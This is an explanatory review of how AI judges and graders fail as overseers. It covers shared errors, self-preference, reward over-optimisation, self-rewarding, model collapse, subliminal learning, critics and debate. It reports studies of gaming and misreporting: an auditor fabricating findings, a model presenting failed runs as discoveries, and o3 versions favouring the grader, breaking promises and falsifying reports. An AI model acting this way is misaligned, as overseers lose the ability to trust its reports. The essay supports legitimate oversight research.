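In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. One possible reason is that as models improve, they still get the same misleading questions wrong. Another is that they learn from much the same text. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but another model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

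Newer language models still tend to make the same errors as one another, and as a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The study counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the human label. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a similar classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

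Jev is far cheaper than the language models, so a developer might let it handle the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saved money. But because the second judge was mostly wrong on the same cases as the first, accuracy improved by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to decide which cases to pass on.

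### Nine judges with two votes

Another precaution is to let several models vote. If judges are right more often than not and make independent errors, a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct.

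The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between the errors of two judges. For these nine, ρ was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two other collections, the majority did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, because the weaker judges outvoted it. But a developer can identify the best judge only by testing the judges on questions with known answers.

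Even when all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and choosing only the best judge from each model family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. The most similar pair of judges came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

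Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with a narrow majority of people isn't clearly wrong. But when Kohli looked only at the pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were worth 2.0. More complex ways of combining the votes helped little, since they can't recover information that none of the judges supplied.

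### Finding shared errors through contradictions

All these measurements need the right answers, which a developer doesn't have for most of what a model writes. Gorbett and colleagues therefore devised a check that finds some shared errors without them. They ask both models about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

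Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim. The check reveals only those six, so it shows that false agreement is at least 6%, when the real figure is 10%. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, for example by saying that 61 is larger and denying that it is smaller. These answers are consistent, so nobody can distinguish them from correct verdicts without knowing which number is larger.

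An AI judge can easily miss a fabrication when it has learned the same error as the model it checks. If both models have learned the same wrong birthday for a chemist, both will accept that date and reject the correct one.

The check reveals less when the models are more consistent, because they leave fewer contradictions to find. A low count of contradictions therefore doesn't prove that two models seldom share errors. Language models tend to say yes too often, which produces many contradictions. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' text verdicts, depending on the collection, and 5% to 77% for the probes. The check also needs pairs in which exactly one claim is true, and these are harder to write for ordinary prose than for numbers.

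On the three harder collections used for this test, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, compared with under 3% on simple facts. Reviewers can find more of the false claims by starting with those the probes were least sure about. If they have time to check a tenth of the accepted claims, 23% of those they read are false when chosen this way, compared with 10% when chosen at random. This won't help with false claims that both models are confident about.

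The experiment used fixed claims that neither model had written. In practice, a judge often checks an answer that another model wrote, and Gorbett and colleagues think the two models' errors may overlap more in that case.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared errors also distort judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers could estimate each model's real accuracy from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

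To test whether this was a general pattern, they needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward two models for both being accurate. They started from this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The final version of the measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

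A judge can miss a related model's errors even without recognising its style, because the two may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially related ones. Models more accurate than the judge lost points for being right where it was wrong. A weak judge could therefore penalise a student model during training for correcting an error that the judge also makes.

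Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, may also have other causes, such as style. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

A model may also fail to recognise its own mistakes. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do. In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

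An AI judge's preference for AI work is not always a bias. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge usually preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to those by well-paid human experts. So did former journal editors, who did not know which were which. The bias can also be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. One reason may be that stories have no correct answer that a judge and a writer could both get wrong.

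### Corrections that the judge did not recognise

A judge that shares a model's errors may also fail to recognise when someone has corrected them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this by having models revise faulty answers with and without a user's correction.

There were two kinds of faulty answer. For the first, Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, it reversed a cause and its effect, or removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. It also wrote a correction like one a user might give. The second kind came from 1,000 cases in real conversations where users had objected to an answer, asked again or asked for clarification. Another model had found these messages,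 and Gemini 3 Flash removed those that reflected only personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with the correction and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the correction and judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the request and the two revisions, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last row of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the correction had fixed the problem and the other had not.

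| | Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | Qwen3-8B, planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | Qwen3-8B, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired without the correction (%) | 86.3 | 49.2 | 70 | 26 |
| Repaired with the correction (%) | 95.6 | 80.8 | 89 | 53 |
| Judge preferred the only repaired answer (%) | 54.6 | 80.9 | 34 | 54 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives repair rates of 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on the planted errors, but the benefit is large either way. Even a vague objection helped, much as a plain "Huh?" does in conversation between people. When told only that something was wrong, Gemini repaired about 3% more of the planted errors and Qwen about 10% more.

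The judge could detect the planted errors when nothing else had changed. It preferred the original answer to its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. But revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without a correction contained more changes to tone and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave these changes too much weight.

The models also judged poorly where they repaired poorly. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the correction. Qwen was right 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, compared with about 81% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stronger judge therefore helps, as long as it is much more capable than the model it checks.

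The results for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted errors, because a model also decided which answers counted as repaired. When people checked a sample of its decisions, their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. A real user's objection may be mistaken, and it often doesn't give the right answer, so a revision can satisfy the user without being correct. So in some of the cases behind the 34% and 54%, the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer.

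Nobody checked the judge's comparisons by hand, because people found the long, varied answers too difficult to compare. Ties also counted as failures, so 34% is less bad than it would be if the judge had always had to choose. The 54.6% for planted errors is better evidence, since people confirmed that most of the sampled errors were real and agreed well with the model about which ones had been repaired. It is still a poor result for a judge stronger than the model it was judging.

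Gemini fixed more errors when it had a user's correction, but across all the planted errors, this judge preferred its revisions without a correction 37.8% of the time and those with one 27.2%. A developer who tested user corrections with this judge could easily conclude that they were worthless. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that earlier researchers underestimated user feedback for this reason. They suggest that the corrections contain information the models lack, in which case a developer couldn't replace them with more feedback from similar models.

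### People share errors too

Human raters also make the same mistakes as one another. People in Asch's experiments went along with actors who gave wrong answers, and crowd-workers sometimes preferred a convincing falsehood to a correction. It would be unfair to reject AI judges for a fault that people have to the same degree.

The available comparison suggests that people share errors less than models do. Kohli estimated that panels of human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same material. The human estimate used ten labels per item drawn from the pool of 100, so it could not track particular people's errors from item to item. It also favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of them had chosen, and a misconception shared by the majority would have counted as correct.

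People's ratings are more independent of one another than AI judges' ratings are, but each person is not necessarily more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch studied six collections of essays, dialogues and answers. In four of them, the AI judges agreed with the human labels better than an individual person agreed with the average of the other raters. But in five of the six, the AI judges agreed with one another more than the human raters did. If people's errors are more scattered, averaging several people's ratings removes more of the error than averaging several AI judges' ratings.

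For catching fabrications, whether people share errors with the model matters more than whether they share errors with one another. The better checker from the first example is a model that accepts 5% of false claims. A careless person who checks its verdicts and accepts 30% of false claims would still expose 70% of its errors if they err independently of the model. An AI judge that accepts only 10% of false claims would expose 43% of those errors if its own errors had a correlation of 0.36 with the model's.

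People are not fully independent of a model that learned from human writing, and they probably share many of its popular misconceptions. They are more likely to catch errors about things they have seen, such as a command that failed on their computer. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot for the verdict, as some of OpenAI's contractors did, loses this advantage.

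## What happens when models are trained on AI feedback round after round?

Developers usually use an AI judge more than once. They train a model on the judge's verdicts, let the improved model write new answers, and have the judge grade those too. How much this can reduce fabrication depends more on whether the judge repeats the same mistakes than on how many it makes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and half of them contain a fabrication. An AI judge accepts all 500 sound answers and 25 of the fabricated ones, so 4.8% of the accepted answers contain a fabrication. If the developer trains the model on the accepted answers and it learns to fabricate at that rate, one round cuts the share of its answers with fabrications from 50% to 4.8%.

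If the 25 mistakes were random, the judge will again miss about one fabrication in twenty, and a second round will cut the share of fabrications from 4.8% to about 0.25%. But a judge with no information about a chemist's birthday will accept an invented one every time. If all 25 mistakes came from gaps like this, the judge can't detect any of the fabrications that survive the first round. It will accept all of the next 1,000 answers, including the 48 false ones, and further rounds won't lower the share.

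The share of these fabrications can even rise if the judge scores them above sound answers, for instance because an invented reference looks better than an admission that there is none. Even a slight preference, like the one for agreeable answers in the earlier calculation, can multiply the odds of a fabrication by 2.7. If each round starts from the latest model and multiplies the odds again, the share grows from 4.8% to 12% after one round, 27% after two and 50% after three, while the judge's average score keeps rising.

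### The shape of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a rising score diverges from real quality. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the smallest about two thousand times smaller, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the large reward model's scores.

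They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, has the model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the large model's average score, R, followed a simple curve:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the average log-ratio that appears in the RLHF penalty. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the small reward model's faults lower it.

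If a is 1 and b is 0.25 (invented values), best-of-n sampling reaches its highest real score, 1.0, at a distance of 2, or picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises the distance to 3 and lowers the real score to 0.75, even though the small reward model rates these answers higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

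Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, and its performance peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing the model for drifting from that start helped no more than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

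Random errors in the score can't explain the fall in quality. If the score were true quality plus unrelated noise, and both varied equally along a bell curve, an answer rated 2 points above average would typically be 1 point above average in true quality. Half of any gain in score would come from lucky errors, but quality would never decline. For quality to decline, the reward model must systematically overrate certain answers, as the judge with no information about birthdays does.

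"Real quality" in this experiment was measured only by a larger model's scores, so the curve doesn't show that answers became less true. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same shape of curve for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Developers still can't look up where the peak will be. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier research often took the reward model as given and didn't examine how much optimisation its training data could support.

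In an experiment at Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover bad behaviour that the researchers had planted in them. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. With both, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

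They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and added innocent targets, which had nothing to find and made up half of the training in the best version. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99. Comparisons were harder to exploit than separate scores, but the innocent targets were also needed to keep false alarms rare. The researchers could include them because they knew which targets were innocent, but a developer checking ordinary answers usually doesn't know which ones are free of errors.

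### When a model can improve itself

Some training loops improve a model even when it judges its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that human ratings could limit models that might otherwise exceed human ability, and that a separate reward model can't improve while the main model trains. They had Meta's Llama 2 70B write several answers to each request, score them and learn from pairs of better and worse answers. The improved model then repeated the process in the next round.

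After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and it had also become better at judging. But AlpacaEval scores measure an AI judge's preferences, so they don't show whether the answers are true. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, where an answer has to be correct and not just appealing. To address this, it has the model judge each step of a solution.

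Self-training can work because checking an answer is sometimes easier than writing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only minutes to check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the "generation-verification gap". They study a loop in which a model checks its own answers, keeps or favours those that pass, and trains on the result. The gap is roughly the improvement from checking, before any training.

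If a model gets 400 of 1,000 problems right, then checks its work and accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, it keeps 320 right answers and 120 wrong ones. About 73% of the answers it keeps are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, a gap of 33 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the answers it kept would still be 40% right and the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues found that one version of this gap grows steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, so stronger models have more to gain from checking themselves.

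Checking an obscure fact is not much easier than stating it, because recognising the chemist's correct birthday takes the same information as producing it. A model that never learned the date can at best detect its uncertainty and decline to answer, as with VeriFY.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case where the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Training then makes the model more certain of whichever answer it already favoured, right or wrong. With a penalty strength of 1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to square each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%. A model that gives the right date a 60% probability and a wrong one 40% moves to 69% for the right date after one round and 84% after two. If it starts with 40% for the right date, it falls to 31% and then 16%.

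Training a model on its own judgments can have widely varying results if it has no criteria to judge by. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a two-billion-parameter model answer questions, mostly about itself, then choose its own reward from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started with the same model and the same questions in the same order, but produced somewhat different models. The original model always said correctly that it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Some of the trained versions claimed to be Llama-3, and one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, and a developer would normally give a judge instructions, but it shows that training a model on its own scores can introduce false statements that the original model did not make.

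Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts were informative, because language models sometimes get better at mathematics when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of an open model, OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. The researchers trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The two versions responded differently, so part of what looks like learning from feedback must come from the state of the model itself. A developer who wants to credit the judge for an improvement should compare its results with those from random rewards.

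### Forgetting what is rare

Training on model-written text can make models worse even when no judge is involved. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety in models that learn from the output of earlier models. They trained each new model on text from the one before. In their best-known example, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that Shumailov's team found the same kind of decline in two simpler types of model.

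Sampling alone can make models lose facts. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a certain fact, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case no later model can recover it. If each model repeats facts as often as it read them, this fact has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. A fact mentioned in one in ten documents would almost certainly survive. Base models are also most likely to fabricate rare facts, so collapse would make fabrication worse.

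At the extreme, a model would produce the same fragment of text forever, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls "total collapse". *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the model's drift as a random walk and finds that collapse comes faster when each round of learning is biased. An AI judge that consistently favours one kind of answer could add such a bias, though the paper doesn't test this.

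*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, objects that these experiments throw away the original data after the first round. In practice, new text is added to the old. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they prove that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each batch replaces the last, but soon levels off if the batches accumulate. When they accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its errors have little effect, and the total error never exceeds about 1.6 times the error after the first round. Experiments with language models and other generative models showed the same pattern.

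Since then, the disagreement has narrowed. Researchers on both sides accept that a model trained only on its predecessor's output deteriorates, and that original data can prevent a runaway decline. They have not settled how much original data is enough or how much the model-written part hurts performance. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and model-written data does worse than one trained on real data alone. Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse", which some researchers use for any loss of quality and others only for a loss that keeps growing.

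These results come from theory and from fairly small models trained on unselected output. Developers of large models filter the model-written data they use, and filtering with reliable outside evidence can make that data better than the text it came from. Keeping the original data guards against forgetting, but it won't remove a fabrication that the filter accepts, such as a made-up birthday for the chemist, because the original text may never mention the date.

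### Traits that leave no statement to check

A filter also works only if there is something in the data it can detect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model (the teacher) to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model (the student), fine-tuned only on such numbers, sometimes acquired the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. The original study found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, mainly when teacher and student had started from the same base model.

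A trait trained into one model can persist through several generations of models trained on each other's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a model a fondness for owls by training it on text about them. They then trained three chains of ten models, with each model learning from numbers written by the one before it. The fondness showed in 56% of test answers from the first generation and 21% from the tenth, compared with none of 300 answers from the untouched base model. A measure of the trait in the models' internal activity fell more slowly, to between 47% and 58% of its level in the model trained on owl text. The answers alone would therefore understate how much of the trait remained.

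The cause is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small addition to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't settle the question for the GPT models. The experiments also concern preferences, such as a love of owls, which are very different from false factual claims, such as a wrong birthday. Still, if a general habit such as overconfidence spread in this way, an AI judge that checked every claim in the training data would find nothing wrong.

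### What real training runs show

Gao's reward models, Zhong's self-scoring model and the number sequences are all deliberate constructions. Evidence from developers' own training runs is scarcer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supplies some from 318 post-training runs. Its developers borrowed an idea from population genetics, that a trait spreads faster if it is already common and if it brings an advantage:

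change per batch = c · prevalence · advantage

Prevalence is how often a behaviour appears after supervised fine-tuning, advantage is how much extra reward it earns, and c is a constant for the training recipe. By this rule, a type of fabrication found in 5% of answers grows five times as fast as an equally rewarded type found in 1%. A behaviour that never appears can't grow, which fits Granite's failure to learn to abstain on mathematics problems.

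A related equation uses the spread of scores among a model's answers to the same request, since training can't favour any answer if they all score the same. The developers set its constant from a single run, and its predictions for all 318 had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward. They used such forecasts to design filters and changes to the reward that suppressed formulaic structure and needless formatting. A developer can apparently predict and counter a bias in the reward, but someone has to notice it first, and a plausible fabrication is usually harder to notice than formatting.

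A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers did this with four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

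To do this, they fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies shows whose preference counts for more:

gap = rate of single quotes if the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes if the users do

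A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared the grader's preference. Contrasting the two removes that ambiguity. The researchers repeated the procedure with two other choices of coding style, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in place of users.

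On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against every rival. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it did poorly with the model meant to please users.

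They then tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Share of promises broken (%) | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty | 40 | 87 |
| Documents say the reverse | 24 | 9 |

The late version had broken its promise at about the higher rate even before it read the documents. How much its honesty depended on the grader changed during training. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. This suggests that a model may report results truthfully when it expects them to be checked and make them up otherwise.

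Although the run was real, the beliefs were artificial, and these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The finding also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), an independent researcher, tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3 had probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results can be right.

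### Why following the grader might spread

Højmark and colleagues call this tendency "reward-seeking". In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers, distinguishes it from cheating on a test. A model can cheat by repeating a trick that once scored well, without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well, and behaves properly if it expects the grader to notice a trick. Meinke's example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents arrived at the idea of breaking into a company while pursuing a higher score, though training had surely never rewarded them for doing so.

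Such reasoning could spread because it is useful on almost any task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

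The Beam formula can illustrate the idea with invented numbers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a trick that works on one kind of task, 0.1% reason about the grader, and both earn the same extra reward where they work. If training consists only of that kind of task, the trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as reasoning about the grader. With a hundred kinds of task, the trick still works on only one, while reasoning about the grader works on all of them and gets ten times as much reinforcement as the trick.

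An earlier mathematical toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. With enough variety in the training tasks, reward-seeking dominated by the end even when it was very rare at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several models and training set-ups, but the rise in o3 has not yet been traced to variety, and the Olmo result suggests that other conditions may matter. Developers commonly add new kinds of task and new graders to stop a model from exploiting the faults of any single one. If the prediction holds, this variety would also reward the model for working out what each grader checks.

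## How can limited human feedback keep AI supervisors accurate?

An AI judge that keeps making the same mistakes needs correction from someone who doesn't make them. People can often provide it, but a model may write a hundred thousand answers in training, and a person may need most of an hour to check one. Developers therefore have to choose which answers people check and how to use their corrections most effectively.

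### Correcting the judge during training

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge often. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI safety research projects. In each case, a judge based on the same model scored the answers. After a period of training, an expert wrote detailed comments on some of the newest answers, the researchers used the comments to update the judge, and training resumed. New answers are more useful for this than old ones because training changes what the model writes.

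A stronger AI model, Claude Opus, played the expert, so the experiment simulated human feedback and contained no human comments.

Ye and Benton measured success by the share of a gap that each method recovered:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gave all three scores. Training directly on the expert's scores produced the best result and took on the order of 100,000 assessments. For the stories, the best score was 39 points above the starting score on a 100-point scale, so recovering 35% of the gap meant gaining about 14 points. The fractions in the table compare the number of expert assessments used with the number that direct training needed.

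| How the judge used the expert's comments | Stories: gap recovered (%) | Stories: assessments | Research plans: gap recovered (%) | Research plans: assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | – | 39 | – |
| As a rubric in its prompt | 35 | 1/50 | 35 | 1/30 |
| As examples for fine-tuning | about 80 | 1/20 | 100 | 1/10 |

Fine-tuning closed the whole gap for stories too, using a third as many assessments as the direct method. Rubrics were cheaper, but they hardly helped with stories after the first update, and they did no better than the judge's original instructions for the research plans.

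The expert's comments mattered more than its scores. A judge that learned only from the scores became easy to exploit within 200 training steps of every update, while one that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both. Unlike a score of 62, a comment that the ending is predictable identifies a fault that the judge can look for in other stories.

The choice of which answers the expert commented on made no measurable difference. Ye and Benton tried random answers, answers the judge scored inconsistently, and answers on which the judge and expert disagreed most. They tested this only for the handful of examples that go into a prompt, and ran each method only once or twice.

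They also measured the quality of stories and plans, not their truth. An expert's comment that a reference doesn't exist could lead a judge to flag references as doubtful, but the judge would still need a way to look them up.

### Critics that point out errors

A person checking an answer can miss errors too, and another model can help by pointing out possible ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do this for computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could easily tell which critiques had missed it. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with these rankings as the preference labels.

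CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. At 50 minutes each, a person would need 2,500 hours to make the 3,000 assessments that began Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning run.

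But CriticGPT also invented bugs, much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted those they disagreed with. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.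 Still, CriticGPT can help a developer short of reviewers choose which answers to recheck, even if three in four of those answers turn out to have no serious problem.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model with the improved ratings, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. In a recent study by Elasky and others, cited in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

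### Debate before a judge

If a critic can invent an error, it makes sense to let another model reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models argue for their answers in front of a human judge, each trying to win. In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that each model chose as its strongest, not every argument about the two places.

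The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose a model claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It must then state how many are in each half of the range. If its two numbers add up to 170, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The model then divides that half in the same way, and after about ten divisions the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an astronomical amount of time.

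A human judge may get even a quick check wrong, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 5%, one round lets a false claim through at most 25% of the time, and three independent rounds at most 1.6%. Repeating the check doesn't reduce the error this way if the person misunderstands it in the same way every time.

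*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the main experiment with language models. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that they hadn't read. The debaters had read it and could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

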